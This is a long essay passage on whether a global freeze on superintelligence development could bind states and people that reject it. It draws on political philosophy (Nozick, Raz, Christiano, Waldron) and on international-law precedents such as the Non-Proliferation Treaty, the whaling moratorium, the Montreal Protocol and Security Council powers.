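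In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each resident is assigned one day a year to run it, playing records and telling stories. You have enjoyed some of the broadcasts by the time your turn comes. Nozick thinks you may refuse, because other people can't put you in their debt by giving you things you never asked for. An objector to the freeze could likewise deny that she owes anything to a coalition that claims to have saved her from superintelligence.

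George Klosko, a political theorist, replied that some goods, such as national defence and protection from deadly diseases, are unlike the entertainment because nobody can live a decent life without them. We may presume that everyone wants these goods, whatever else they want. A scheme that supplies them can require people to contribute if the goods are also worth the burden to those who must contribute, and if the scheme shares its benefits and burdens fairly.

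Not being killed by a superintelligence is a good of this sort, and nobody can be excluded from it. But objectors usually dispute the scheme. They want to survive as much as anyone does, and think that the freeze will make no difference, or that the real danger is letting a less scrupulous developer build superintelligence in secret. National defence raises the same difficulty with pacifists who think that an army makes war more likely. Klosko's reply succeeds against people who want protection but would rather leave the burden to others, though it is less successful against people who sincerely doubt that they are being protected.

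If it is wrong for a laboratory to build a superintelligence despite the freeze, it is wrong because it endangers others, so fair play is also the wrong complaint to make against it. The principle is more relevant to objectors such as a small state with no laboratories that benefits from the safety but refuses to pay for inspectors.

These people would owe their share of the narrow freeze if the danger is real and the burdens are fair. Making the burdens fair would take some work. The MIRI draft's controls on chip-making, for instance, would give poorer countries grounds for complaint unless somebody compensated them. The broad freeze fails on Klosko's terms because he counts protection from disease as an indispensable good, and a permanent halt to medical invention would deprive people of much of it.

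### A duty to support just institutions

The fair play argument is hard to apply to anyone who has received no benefit or who returns it. By 1971 Rawls had moved away from it as an account of what ordinary citizens owe, and turned to a natural duty of justice, which people have without doing anything to acquire it. Under this duty, everyone must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and must help set up new ones when they can do so without much burden. For a freeze, the argument is that people have a claim to security against strangers' experiments, that only common rules can provide it, and that everyone must cooperate with a just institution that succeeds in providing it.

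Critics of this theory usually object that it can't explain why a Briton owes more to British institutions than to equally just French ones. Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, answered that some principles of justice have a limited range because they settle claims among a particular set of people, such as those who share a country's resources. People within the range must accept the institution's rulings, while outsiders must only refrain from obstructing it. A worldwide freeze almost entirely avoids the critics' objection, since everyone on Earth is within its range and the theory doesn't have to explain why anyone owes more to one institution than to a rival.

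But somebody has to set the range. Course notes from Pomona College describe Simmons's objection, in which an imaginary institute for the advancement of philosophy makes a rule, announces that it will administer the rule, and tells everyone to comply. A coalition that declares the whole world within its range looks uncomfortably like that institute. A follower of Waldron could reply that some ranges aren't arbitrary. Kant's case for a common legal order applies to people who can't avoid affecting one another, and that means all of us if one laboratory can endanger everyone. I find this persuasive, but it shows only that some institution should cover everybody, not which one. If Washington and Beijing each ran a just and workable freeze and each demanded sole control of inspections, the duty of justice wouldn't determine whose inspectors a third country should admit. Waldron allows consent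 a role in choosing among bodies that could do the job, so his theory doesn't dispense with consent entirely.

*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* raises a different worry, that Waldron confuses the duty of justice with the duty not to harm people. Under a freeze, the two duties would not cover the same people. A company that starts training a superintelligence may be violating the duty not to harm, whatever institutions exist. A chip engineer whose research the MIRI draft would prohibit endangers nobody directly. If she must stop, it is because a just scheme needs her to, so the case for binding her depends on the natural duty of justice.

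The narrow freeze is binding for her only if it is just and effective. A freeze that a major power openly ignored would ruin her career without protecting anyone. The broad freeze can't qualify, because an institution that forbids harmless medicines forever is hardly just, and people have no natural duty to support unjust institutions.

### Deferring to those who judge better

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives the most direct answer to Wolff. Raz thinks authority exists to serve the people under it. A person already has reasons, for example, not to poison herself or crash into other cars. If she would follow those reasons better by accepting someone's directives than by relying on her own judgement, that person normally has legitimate authority over her. She should then let the directive replace her own weighing of the reasons, because weighing everything again each time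 would bring back the mistakes it was meant to prevent. This makes the patient and doctor, an awkward exception in Wolff's account, a model case of legitimate authority.

Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. Raz remarks that an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on questions of drug safety, though the rest of us are. Similarly, a leading AI researcher might know more than the inspectors about the risks of a training run, and so might not be under their authority on that question.

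But she may still need a common rule. Two laboratory directors might both believe that they should slow down, yet keep going because each expects the other to. Both know plenty about AI, but neither can stop the other. A body able to stop both would help each director do what they already think is right. This is the best Razian case for a narrow freeze, and I think it's strong as long as the directors share that belief.

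Raz's account is harder to apply to an objector who thinks superintelligence would be safe. It concerns the reasons people actually have, whatever they believe, so the freeze may have authority over her if she is wrong about the danger, even though she denies it, but has none if she is right. That may be correct as philosophy, but it gives the two sides no way to settle their dispute, because each will judge whether the authority is legitimate by its own belief about the danger. Raz could reply that any account of authority must allow people to be mistaken about it. He also accepts that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing a spouse is plainly one of these, and a people's choice of its technological future might be another, as long as it doesn't endanger other peoples.

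To justify the broad freeze, someone would have to show that every inventor in the world, including one working on water filters, would follow her own reasons better if she stopped inventing forever, and nobody could show that.

### An equal say

Thomas Christiano begins with the disagreement that is a problem for Raz. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) he argues that people who share a world have equally important interests and must settle many matters together. They disagree about how to do so, and everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour people like himself. People must therefore be able to see that they are being treated as equals, and not merely be treated as equals according to somebody's private theory of what equality requires. Giving each person an equal say is a form of equal treatment that everyone can see. Someone who disregards the outcome of a fair vote puts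 his own judgement above everyone else's, which wrongs them.

This gives objectors a reason to comply even if they are right about the danger. But Christiano holds that a majority can't use its authority to take away anyone's equal say or basic liberties, and that this authority is weaker when there is a persistent minority.

The argument is harder to apply to the whole world. Christiano relies on people having roughly equal stakes in the whole set of decisions they make together, and he doubts that they do internationally. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that if people have unequal stakes and equal votes, Christiano must call the resulting law illegitimate. Christiano prefers a system in which democratic states negotiate agreements on fair terms. According to Lefkowitz, the real advantage of this system when stakes are unequal is that states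 have moral discretion over whether to enter an agreement. A worldwide freeze would remove that discretion.

Everyone has one life to lose, so the stakes are nearly equal if the freeze is needed and fails. Supporters might answer that this makes extinction the exception, but the freeze itself would burden people very unequally. A man with an incurable disease may be giving up his only hope, while a healthy 30-year-old gives up cheaper legal advice.

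Even so, the narrow freeze fits Christiano's view better than it fits most other views, because it includes a vote every five years. But the fit depends on objectors having an equal say in those votes. The stipulated 70 per cent only measures opinion, and learning that most people agree doesn't give the rest a say. The broad freeze would be illegitimate even if 70 per cent voted for it, because there would be no later votes and everyone born afterwards would have no say.

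### A standard for global institutions

All these theories were built for individuals and states. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) sets out a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council.

They first reject three simpler tests. Requiring every state's consent gives tyrannies a veto, and a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is worth more, but a weak democracy that can't afford to stay out of the WTO hardly joins it voluntarily, and people in undemocratic countries get no hearing. Global democracy would need a worldwide public with a free press, functioning institutions and some shared sense of what it is deciding about, none of which exists. In place of these they propose the following:

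- **Democratic consent.** Democratic states that respect rights should give their continuing consent. Without it there is a strong presumption against the institution, though not every such state must agree.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must supply benefits that people can't get otherwise, and no feasible and morally acceptable alternative should be significantly better.
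- **Integrity.** Its conduct must roughly match its own procedures and goals.
- **Openness to correction.** It must produce reliable information, explain itself to those who hold it to account, and let outsiders challenge who those people are and what standards they apply.

These are presumptions rather than strict conditions. An institution that fails one or two of them can still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough, nothing better is available, and it is able and willing to improve. Some democratic refusals also count for less than others. Buchanan and Keohane say that a body set up to restrain unjust wars would be no less legitimate if a democracy fighting an unjust war opposed it. Supporters of a freeze will want to say the same about a democracy that is racing to build superintelligence, but that assumes the race is wrong, which that democracy denies.

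The narrow freeze could meet this standard, though the last item would be difficult. Outsiders can't easily check whether the danger has passed if they can't read the research that the MIRI draft prohibits. Supporters would have to let independent scientists, including some who oppose the freeze, read it in confidence. The broad freeze fails the standard even in an emergency, because nobody could revise its goals and the narrow freeze would be a better alternative.

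The standard has a more serious limit. Buchanan and Keohane adopted a weaker idea of legitimacy than the one philosophers use for states, partly because global institutions generally don't wield coercive power. An institution that meets their standard has the right to make rules and attach consequences to breaking them, which is far less than the right to bomb a data centre.

### Whether survival excuses undemocratic rule

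Buchanan and Keohane accept a lower standard of legitimacy when the alternatives are grim. Some people would lower it much further and say that asking permission is too dangerous when humanity faces extinction. *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (Porter and Gibbons 2024) makes the most careful argument in this direction, but its conclusion is much more modest.

They work within Rawls's theory, which makes democracy a requirement of justice. The parties in the original position don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that got everyone killed. Rawls also accepts that meeting basic needs comes before even the basic liberties, because the liberties are useless to people whose basic needs aren't met. The parties would therefore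 care a great deal about existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates at about one in six over the next century.

Porter and Gibbons then argue that democracies are badly placed to reduce such risks. Most voters know little about politics and have little incentive to learn more or reason carefully, since learning takes time and a single vote changes almost nothing. Politicians who want re-election prefer benefits that appear before the next election. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always handles these risks best, which gives the parties a significant reason not to require it. They should permit experiments with other systems, such as giving better-informed citizens more power or choosing legislators by lot.

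Porter and Gibbons don't deny that existing democracies do better than existing dictatorships, but they suggest that liberal institutions may deserve the credit. They also point out that doing better than today's dictatorships doesn't show that democracy is better than systems nobody has tried. They compare the parties to a man at a racecourse who sees a horse limp past with three legs in casts. He doesn't know that the other horses are healthy, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win.

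The same comparison shows that the argument gives little support to a freeze imposed without a vote. The man has learned nothing about which other horse to back, and doubts about democracy are likewise no evidence that a council of two governments, or a dominant superpower, would judge the risks any better. Officials who don't face elections have failings too. Porter and Gibbons also keep every other requirement of Rawls's theory, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and they expressly exclude autocratic and arbitrary government. Any inequality in political power would have to benefit those who get less of it. Porter and Gibbons don't claim that the parties should reject democracy all things considered, because they set aside Rawls's argument that political equality supports people's self-respect.

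Their remedy is also awkward to apply worldwide. Experiments are informative when different societies try different systems and compare the results. If a single body governed the whole world, there would be nothing to compare it with, and if it turned out badly there might be no second attempt. Porter and Gibbons themselves count universal oppression as an existential catastrophe if humanity could never recover from it.

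So the argument gives some support to a narrow freeze run by people who aren't directly answerable to voters, such as a randomly chosen assembly advised by scientists, provided it protects other liberties and can be replaced. It counts against the broad freeze because, on the same argument, a sensible policy on existential risk plausibly includes developing ways to deal with dangers we can't yet prevent.

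### Permission without consent

If they succeed, some of these arguments permit a narrow freeze, and some give objectors a duty to go along with it. None of them means that the objectors agreed to it. So supporters should not tell an objector that she has "really" accepted the freeze, even if she benefits from it or would have chosen it behind a veil of ignorance.

A government that freely consents to halt development for 20 years still owes its partners something if it decides after eight that the danger was exaggerated, because it gave its word. An objector made no such promise. If the case for binding her was that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, that case no longer holds once scientists find a reliable way to control it, even if the treaty has 15 years left. A majority vote to continue would settle the matter only for someone who accepts Christiano's argument and had an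 equal vote. On the other theories, the supporters also owe her evidence, at each renewal, that the danger remains.

Consent can also bind a state to restrictions that the danger doesn't strictly require, so states that signed a treaty and states that didn't could have different obligations under the same freeze. A state that signs a treaty capping its chip production to simplify inspections must keep to the cap. For a state that never signed, each restriction needs its own justification, and making inspections easier may not be enough.

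Supporters could reduce the number of objectors by asking governments to consent to a decision procedure before anyone proposes a freeze. Wolff describes a community whose members unanimously accept compulsory arbitration before they know whose disputes will arise. A member who later loses a case must accept the ruling, because the principles behind it were his own. Governments could similarly agree on how to decide when a technology is dangerous enough to stop, who would judge the evidence, and how to compensate the losers, before they know which of them will be ahead when a freeze is proposed. That would be real consent, at least by those governments. They would have to agree before the leading AI powers become confident of winning, and a state that declined to accept the procedure would not be bound by its results.

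## Check what international law allows against states that refuse

A government that accepts a decision procedure in advance must accept some results it dislikes. None of the 43 refusing states in the test cases has accepted a procedure designed for a technology freeze. But all of them belong to the United Nations, and most belong to other organisations whose decisions can bind members that vote against them. Whether a refusing state is legally free to ignore a freeze therefore depends on what it agreed to earlier.

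### States that stay outside a treaty

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the state must accept the obligation expressly and in writing (United Nations, 1980). A state therefore can't acquire duties under a freeze treaty by staying silent or by enjoying the safety that other states provide. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a scholarly commentary, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states but doesn't treat it as absolute.

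Even if 192 states ratified a freeze, the treaty would not bind the last one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, but it places the duty to enforce the ban on "each State Party". The parties could still take any measures against outsiders that were already legal, such as refusing to sell them chips. That would put pressure on the 43 without legally obliging them to stop, and the harsher measures in the MIRI draft would need some other legal basis.

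The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, shows what can happen to states that refuse to join a treaty. About 190 states have joined, and all but five promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they could build weapons without breaking the treaty. India and Pakistan both tested bombs in May 1998, and most experts believe Israel has them too, though its government won't confirm this. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the 1998 tests and urged India and Pakistan to join the treaty. Neither joined, but ten years later the main nuclear exporters agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology.

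Few other states followed these three, and most people count the treaty as a success. The same record might not be good enough for a freeze on superintelligence, because even three determined outsiders would be too many if a single developer could endanger everyone.

Negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban tried to keep states from staying outside the treaty by providing that it would take effect only after 44 named states had ratified it, which gave each of them a veto. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) listed eight that had still not ratified, among them the United States and China. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, nearly all the nuclear-armed states stopped testing under moratoria they declared themselves. When France resumed testing in 1995, international protests soon persuaded it to stop again. States can evidently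 show restraint without a legal duty to do so, but only as long as they think it worthwhile.

### Custom and the states that keep objecting

Customary law arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. It needs no signatures, and it binds even states that kept quiet while the rule was forming. *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, quotes the scholars Guzman and Hsiang, who argue that if every rule needed everyone's consent, states could agree only on rules that benefited all of them. Custom offers "some modest relief", they write, because a large majority can establish a general rule.

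A state can still avoid being bound by a customary rule if it objects while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. The International Law Commission, an expert body that helps the UN codify the law, stated this exemption in 2018 and repeated it in *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022). The 43 refusing states could easily qualify by saying publicly and repeatedly that they reject the freeze. A government that merely ignored the subject would be in a weaker position.

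It's also doubtful that a customary freeze would form in the first place. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) thought that wide participation in a treaty might help create a general rule if it included the states whose interests were specially affected. For superintelligence, those are surely the states with leading AI companies and chip makers, so acceptance by 150 other states would count for little without the United States. Under the narrow freeze, states would also vote every five years on whether to continue the halt. They would therefore seem to regard it as temporary, which makes it harder to argue that they believe general law requires it.

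Supporters could try to speed things up with a vote in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions don't normally bind members but can be evidence of what states accept as law. The Assembly's attempt to restrict human cloning is a discouraging precedent. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning people to produce children, a practice hardly any government defended. The talks failed because many states also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. On 8 March 2005 the Assembly settled for a declaration calling on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Only 84 of the 191 members voted for it, while 34 voted against and 37 abstained. Britain voted against it and said it would continue to allow embryo cloning for medical research.

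A declaration that covered only cloned babies might have won almost everyone's support. Supporters of a freeze on superintelligence also risk losing support when they add restrictions on chip design and on research that could help someone build superintelligence later. Each restriction may make the freeze more effective, but it also gives more states a reason to object.

### The duty to prevent harm, and the case of solar geoengineering

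Customary international law already requires all 193 UN members to take due care that activities on their territory don't cause significant environmental harm to other states. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty can ever require a state to give up a technology, and solar geoengineering has become a test case. The term covers proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

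Gupta, Biermann and colleagues report in *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* that more than 490 academics and 1,900 civil society organisations support an international agreement not to use the technology. They looked for legal models in restrictions such as those on chemical weapons, landmines and Antarctic mining, and found useful elements but no complete model. Governments can't yet agree even on research. In February 2024 Switzerland submitted a proposal to the UN Environment Assembly to further research, but withdrew it after African states objected.

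Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that states already face limits without a new treaty. She says the duty of prevention applies before any damage occurs and requires more care as the hazard increases. On the most ambitious reading, states must forgo a technology that can't be used without significant harm, while on a much weaker one, the law mainly determines who pays afterwards. Sulyok concedes that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking duty where no material harm had occurred. In July 2025, the ICJ gave her argument some support by advising that the duty of prevention extends to the climate system.

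A lawyer could try to extend this reasoning to superintelligence, since the harms that count include damage to human health and property in other states. She would have to persuade a court that a duty developed for smoke and polluted rivers covers software, and that the harm was foreseeable, which many objectors deny. If she won, the refusing states would owe due care, which each could try to satisfy in its own way, for example by arguing that its strict testing was enough.

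So the duty of prevention probably can't deliver a 20-year halt, and it doesn't support the broad freeze, which would forbid harmless inventions along with dangerous ones. But it weakens the refusing states' claim that they are free to do as they like. They can't exempt themselves by becoming persistent objectors now, because the duty is already part of the law, although they could still dispute its extension to AI.

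### Rules that admit no objectors

A few rules, known as peremptory norms or *jus cogens*, bind even states that persistently object to them. They include the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. Tladi led the UN International Law Commission's work on the subject. In *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions of Peremptory Norms*, he describes even these norms' less disputed effects, such as creating obligations without states' consent, as "nothing short of revolutionary".

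To qualify, a rule must already be part of general international law, usually as custom, and the international community of states as a whole must accept it as a rule that allows no departures. The International Law Commission explained in 2022 that not every state has to accept it, but "a very large and representative majority" must, across regions, legal systems and cultures. The Commission also warns against simply counting states. Public opinion can provide context, but the test is whether states accept the rule, so the 70 per cent public support for the freeze in the test cases would add little.

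The 150 accepting states are 78 per cent of the UN's members. The Commission doesn't say what percentage would be sufficient. Its commentary mentions an American court that declined to treat a ban on the death penalty as peremptory when only 61 countries, or about 32 per cent, had completely abolished it. The 150 are a far larger share, but whether they are representative depends on who the other 43 are. The majority would hardly be representative if the 43 were mostly African states, but it might be if they were scattered around the world and had little else in common.

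The refusing states could also help stop the norm from emerging. The Commission says that persistent objections from several states might be enough to prevent a customary rule from becoming peremptory, even if they don't prevent the rule itself. One or two holdouts probably wouldn't be enough, but 43 might be. No single refusal is a veto, but together they would be evidence that the community of states hasn't accepted the rule.

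Neither freeze looks much like an existing peremptory norm. The Commission's list of eight, which it says isn't exhaustive, contains no ban on developing a technology. It does contain the right of self-determination, which the objectors would invoke. The narrow freeze has a further problem, because a peremptory norm can be changed only by a later peremptory norm, and this freeze would end if it lost a scheduled vote. The broad freeze is permanent enough to meet that requirement, but if states accepted it as peremptory, anyone who wanted to end it would first need another very large and representative majority.

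### Agreeing to be outvoted

States often accept a procedure without knowing what rules it will produce, and how much they have consented to depends on its terms.

The countries that founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 agreed that a three-quarters majority could set catch limits. In 1982 the members voted to set all commercial limits at zero from 1986. Herzog and Parson give the vote as 25 to 7 with five abstentions, one vote more than necessary. But the 1946 convention also let any member exempt itself by objecting within 90 days, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, as its objection allowed. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure and kept whaling under an exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify as research.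 Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

Whaling states had a reasonable complaint about how the majority used its power. The founders created the organisation to set limits for an orderly whaling industry, with advice from scientists. Opponents of whaling later joined, and membership grew from 15 to 37 by the time of the vote. In 1990 the organisation's scientific committee reported that some stocks could support limited hunting, but the majority kept the moratorium, saying that members first needed better ways to enforce catch limits. The committee's chairman resigned. Japan could plausibly say that it had agreed to accept majority decisions about how many whales to catch, but had not agreed to let the majority decide whether catching them was wrong.

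A state that signed the narrow freeze might have the same complaint. Suppose it agreed to a vote every five years on whether superintelligence was still too dangerous, and the majority then voted to continue the freeze because it wanted to protect jobs. The state would have consented to the vote, but arguably not to its use for that purpose.

Russia's objection to a ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea turned out better. In 1993 the parties to the London Convention voted to ban all such dumping. Five states, including Russia, China and Britain, abstained, and nobody voted against. Russia had dumped hundreds of tons in the Sea of Japan that October, and at first it intended to continue. The majority couldn't compel Russia to stop, but it changed its plans when Japan promised to help pay for a treatment plant. Russia withdrew its formal objection in 2005.

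The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, comes closer to real majority rule. Its parties can adopt an "adjustment" that speeds up cuts in a chemical the treaty already controls. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party, and none has the right to object that the whaling convention gives its members. Controlling a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Each state has therefore accepted that others may change how fast it gives up chemicals already covered, but it still decides for itself whether to give up new ones.

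In 1990 the parties used this power to schedule an end to production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, with limited exceptions. Two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. They have made their adjustments by consensus, so they have not tested the power to bind a party that loses a vote. The ozone treaty had advantages that a freeze might lack. Industry found substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries pay for them, and the parties restricted trade with states that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined. The 150 accepting states could copy the adjustment rule to lower a computing limit as training methods improved, but the rule would bind only those states.

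States that accept a procedure should also read its terms carefully. The Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties could extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a formal vote, because a majority clearly supported doing so. States unhappy with the slow pace of nuclear disarmament lost a chance to make the next extension depend on progress. A state considering the narrow freeze should want a clause that limits each renewal to five years and the whole freeze to twenty.

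### What the Security Council could order

All 43 refusing states accepted a much more powerful procedure when they joined the UN. Members agree in the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, Chapter VII lets it order economic measures and, if those would be inadequate, authorise force. It needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Members' obligations under the Charter also take priority over their other treaties. Article 34 doesn't protect a refusing state here, because the state consented to this procedure even though it didn't consent to the freeze.

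The UN Security Council has already ordered one country to stop developing a technology. In December 2006 it unanimously required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, including research and development. Iran called the demand illegal and continued. A worldwide freeze would go further because it would bind every state, whatever each had done. Critics call such general orders legislation and doubt that the UN Charter lets the Council legislate.

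They made this complaint about resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every state to prohibit terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials used to make them. India warned that the Council was taking on a lawmaking role. Pakistan, then a Council member, argued that a body of 15 couldn't properly legislate for the world when five of its members had both vetoes and nuclear weapons, but it voted for the text after negotiators revised it. Supporters answered that existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, and that terrorists could exploit this gap before states finished negotiating a new treaty.

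The supporters had a good argument for Resolution 1540, but it is weaker for a freeze. Almost no government claims a right to let terrorists have nuclear weapons, and the Council stated that it wasn't changing anyone's rights or duties under the main weapons treaties. A freeze would forbid work that some states value highly and may be doing themselves. The Council could follow the precedent quite closely by ordering all states to stop private companies from building superintelligence, but that order would not cover government laboratories. Miotti proposes that parties report suspected work on highly dangerous AI to the Council, but doesn't say what the Council should then do.

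Whether the Security Council can impose the narrow freeze on the 43 refusing states depends on the veto. If none of them is a permanent member, the Council could impose it on all 43, even if they included India. If even one is a permanent member, it can block the freeze for all of them. The United States currently rejects a worldwide halt, so the Council cannot impose the freeze at present. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, are both among the five permanent members, so the Council can never bind either against its will.

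The veto also affects how a freeze would end. If the Council imposed one with no expiry date, lifting it would take a new decision, which a single permanent member could block for decades. If the freeze expired every five years unless renewed, a single permanent member could end it by vetoing the renewal. The narrow freeze resembles this second version. The broad freeze would have no expiry date, and the Council could hardly justify it by claiming that every future invention threatens the peace.

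The other way to bind the 43 through the Charter is to amend it. An amendment takes effect for all members once two-thirds of them have adopted and ratified it, including the five permanent members. That takes 129 of the 193 members, so the 150 accepting states are enough if they include all five permanent members. They could then give a UN body the power to run a freeze and bind every state that remained in the organisation. The founders accepted in 1945 that a member might leave if an amendment changed its obligations in a way it couldn't accept.

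### What the majority is trying to achieve

Objectors may find a halt easier to accept if they know what would end it. Herzog and Parson sort moratoria into three types according to their purpose:

- **Risk-management moratoria** suspend a poorly understood activity while people assess its dangers and learn to control them. Biologists did this in 1974 with certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Some thought the danger exaggerated, but all of them complied, and a conference in February 1975 recommended resuming most of the work under safety rules.
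- **Principled-conflict moratoria** arise when opponents think an activity is wrong whatever its risks. American restrictions on fetal research are the clearest example.
- **Bargaining moratoria** stop the parties from doing something tempting that would wreck a negotiation. In 1997 the United States promised not to lease oil tracts in a disputed part of the Gulf of Mexico until it had reached an agreement with Mexico.

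Many moratoria, including the one on whaling, combine concern about risk with moral objection. Scientists could report that some species were safe to hunt, but this couldn't satisfy people who thought killing any whale was wrong. Supporters usually present the narrow freeze as risk management. If many of them believe that nobody should ever build a mind superior to ours, evidence of safety won't change their votes, and objectors will have good reason to distrust the five-yearly review. The broad freeze has no conditions for ending it, so it isn't a moratorium in Herzog and Parson's sense.

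They also say that a risk-management moratorium should cover the dangerous activity without stopping the research needed to understand it. Under the narrow freeze, safety research must therefore continue, including in refusing states, and somebody will have to decide which experiments count as safety research. This was easier for the biologists, who could study ways of containing organisms without performing the riskiest experiments. They were also a fairly small profession and expected to wait months, not 20 years, so their willingness to comply is weak evidence of what a government would do.

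A freeze could work partly as a bargaining moratorium between the United States and China, with each side stopping because the other does. Herzog and Parson think such arrangements must be fair enough that all the parties are willing to comply. But this standard covers only the parties, so a moratorium could be fair to both countries and still be unfair to the 43 states outside it.

### Lawful and legitimate

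If the Security Council imposed the narrow freeze on a refusing state, lawyers might well conclude that it had acted legally, but that wouldn't settle whether it had the moral right to do so. The UN had 51 founding members, and most of today's 193 joined later under a Charter they hadn't written. Many joined soon after independence, when staying out of the only worldwide organisation was hardly a realistic choice, which makes their consent morally weaker even though it is legally valid.

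A lawful refusal can also deserve little respect, since Article 34 protects a dictator as much as an elected government. A state that never joined the freeze would break no treaty by building a superintelligence, but if the danger is real, it would be risking the lives of people who had no say in its decision.

Consent to a procedure has the most moral force when a state joined freely, could foresee roughly what the procedure might require, and votes on the same terms as every other member. The ozone adjustments come close to meeting these conditions. A Security Council freeze would not, because only the five permanent members could use a veto to exempt themselves. India might have a legal duty to obey such a freeze, but its 1.4 billion people could fairly object that Britain had a veto and India did not.

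## Decide whose votes count and how large a majority is needed

One answer to India's complaint is to give everyone on Earth an equal vote on the freeze, but somebody has to decide that everyone should have one. If the organisers hold a preliminary vote on who may take part, they must first choose the voters for that vote, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic methods can't settle who belongs to the electorate, because a group has to exist before it can decide anything.

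The result would depend on which states vote. The 150 accepting states would vote to extend the freeze to all 193, while the other 43, voting alone, would reject it. Each group would probably also vote that it should be the one to decide.

Arash Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, thinks the puzzle comes from assuming that a "people" with definite boundaries exists before politics begins. He starts from the whole of humanity instead. No vote chose this starting point either, so the electorate still isn't wholly the product of democratic decisions. But the burden of proof now falls on anyone who wants to limit the vote, for example to the citizens of one country, and they must justify the limit to the people it excludes.

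### Who has a claim to vote

Theorists have mostly looked for a principle that would define the electorate without a vote. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects. Robert Goodin defends it in the first chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024). He argues that people once had good reason to vote only with their neighbours, because they dealt with neighbours more often and more deeply than with others. Governments now regularly affect people on other continents, so he would add a higher tier of government, with limited powers, in which everyone votes on matters that cross borders.

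Abizadeh uses the narrower all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone a government coerces. In his view, coercion always invades a person's independence, even if it leaves her plenty of options, because it subjects her to another's will. He concludes that a democratic government must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces and let them take part in the decision as free equals. He was writing about border guards, who use force on foreigners trying to enter a country where they have no vote. He counts threats as coercion, as well as physical force, and the enforcers of a worldwide ban would threaten everyone on Earth.

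So both principles give all 8.2 billion people a claim to a say in the freeze. They differ on who gets a say when there is no freeze. If an American company trains a superintelligence, it may endanger people in Kenya, but nobody is giving the Kenyans orders or threatening them with penalties. Of the two, only the all-affected principle entitles them to a say in whether the United States allows the training. A government that refuses the freeze on the grounds that its technology policy is its own business therefore needs the all-subjected principle or a narrower one.

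If a person should get a vote because she is forbidden to train a large model, it seems she should also get one because someone else's model might kill her. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties of its own and works best as one part of the all-affected principle.

The political theorist Sarah Song doubts that either principle should be the main basis for deciding who votes. She would keep the electorate within the territorial state, because the state secures the rights voters depend on and its citizens have some sense of solidarity. These are good reasons to be wary of a world parliament, but they are less convincing as a defence of letting one electorate take a risk on behalf of all the others.

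Even a worldwide vote would leave many people out. Roughly three in ten people now alive are under 18. A three-year-old at the start of the narrow freeze would be old enough to vote at the last renewal, in year 15, but nobody younger would ever get a vote on it. Gustaf Arrhenius, writing in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), suggests that "guardian angels" could vote on behalf of future people. It's unclear how a guardian should vote on behalf of people who will exist only if the freeze succeeds.

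In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people who live several generations from now. The usual reason for this view is that a large policy change alters who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so no particular future person ends up better or worse off. If that is right, the all-affected principle gives distant generations no claim to a say in the broad freeze. But since they would live under it, it seems more reasonable to doubt the argument than to ignore them.

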